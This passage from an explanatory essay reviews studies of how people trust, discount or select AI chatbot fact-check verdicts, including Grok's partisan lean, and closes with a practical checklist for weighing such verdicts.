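People could limit the damage by learning which bots to trust, but they seem to need to be told the right answers to do so. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot that argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the always-right bot came to persuade them 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that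 feedback, the always-wrong bot persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%, which the researchers treat as no real difference.

Grok users are mostly in the second situation, since they don't later find out on X whether a verdict was right. Being able to check doesn't remove the problem. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), some participants who could consult other sources accepted the chatbot's answer without looking, and others checked it by asking the same chatbot again.

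### Ignoring a right verdict

The opposite error is to keep a wrong belief after the AI gives a correct answer. In the fact-checking task of *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), the AI was always right, and participants' agreement with it rose from 63.3% to 80.0%. Their wrong answers therefore fell from 36.7% to 20.0%, so more than half of the mistakes remained.

Suspicion of bias makes this error more common. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party's sources, next to a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party. The warning reduced ChatGPT's effect on their belief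 by 28%, and the share who gave up the misconception completely fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. These participants also wrote and argued more, so they were still engaged in the conversation.

Discounting a source that may be biased is sensible. In the worked case, a 28% cut would mean raising credence from 0.50 to 0.68 instead of 0.75, which corresponds to about a 16% chance of steering. The comparison is loose because the experiment measured agreement, not credence, but it suggests that the participants' reaction was not extreme. But a general warning doesn't show whether the bot is biased on a particular claim, and in the experiment it led people to discount answers that matched the economists' consensus.

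The word "AI" doesn't seem to provoke the same suspicion. In three experiments with 3,978 people, Chae and Tewksbury found that fact-checks were as persuasive when readers knew that AI was involved (*Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*). Republicans sometimes saw less political bias in them. Whose AI it is matters more. In the *@Grok Is This True?* experiment, responses split along party lines when the researchers named Grok as the source, but not when they named Perplexity. Grok's accuracy doesn't depend on who is reading, so Republicans and Democrats can't both be giving its name the right weight unless they have different evidence about it.

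Verdicts seem to affect sharing only a little, even when they are right. Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement*, showed Republicans a simulated feed of posts that endorsed statements by Donald Trump. Fact-checking labels cut reactions, reposts and comments on misleading posts by 1.8 percentage points from a baseline of 57.5%. AI labels did this more reliably than labels from independent fact-checkers. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) compared links, a static text and a chatbot in India, Singapore and the United States. Each reduced people's willingness to share false claims by about an eighth of a standard deviation overall, with no clear effect in the United States, where an election campaign was under way. People also share posts to amuse friends or annoy opponents, and a verdict gives them little reason to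 stop.

### Picking a bot that agrees with you

In the second of the two 2026 experiments with political bots, participants chose which bot to use after seeing examples of the outlets each relied on. The left bot's list included The Guardian and MSNBC, and the right bot's included Fox News and Breitbart. Most liberals (88.8%) and moderates (75.4%) chose the left bot, while most conservatives (64.2%) chose the right one. Users on X have sorted themselves similarly between Grok and Perplexity.

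The choice did limited harm in that experiment because the researchers had told both bots to cite fact-checking organisations where possible. The right-leaning bot still did slightly worse, correctly labelling 80–86% of true headlines, compared with 88–91% for the left-leaning bot. Political distance between participant and bot hardly affected how much trust changed, except that in the first experiment a correct "True" verdict raised trust less when both the headline and the bot were far from the participant's own politics.

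Ordinary chatbots may differ more. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports a study of nearly 500 election races in which Grok recommended the Republican candidate 92% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT leaned the other way. Without web access, Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases, so the sources it finds probably account for much of the lean. Recommending a candidate is very different from checking a crime figure, but a partisan who asks his preferred bot whether the mayor's policy failed may get an answer that mostly reflects the bot's lean.

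A reader can guard against favoring verdicts that match her view by choosing a bot for its record before seeing any answer, and by asking herself whether she would have accepted the opposite verdict from it. She can also ask a bot that she expects to contradict her. If its verdict supports her view, that is better evidence than the same verdict from a bot she chose because it usually agrees with her.

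### A checklist

1. Decide what you would do with the answer and how much harm a mistake would cause. If a false repost costs four times what a true one gains, you need to be more than 80% sure.
2. Settle on your own credence before you read the verdict.
3. Look at the claim and at the question above the reply. If the event is only hours old, wait. If the claim is about blame, check only the factual part.
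4. Open the cited source, or find the original figures yourself if the reply gives none.
5. If you can't find them, let the verdict move you only as far as the bot's record on similar claims allows, and less if its owner has a stake in the answer.
6. Ask a second bot only if its answer could change what you do.
7. If you share, link to the source, say only what it supports, and post a correction if you turn out to be wrong.
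8. Write the verdict down and check it when the facts are in, so that you know how far to trust the next one.
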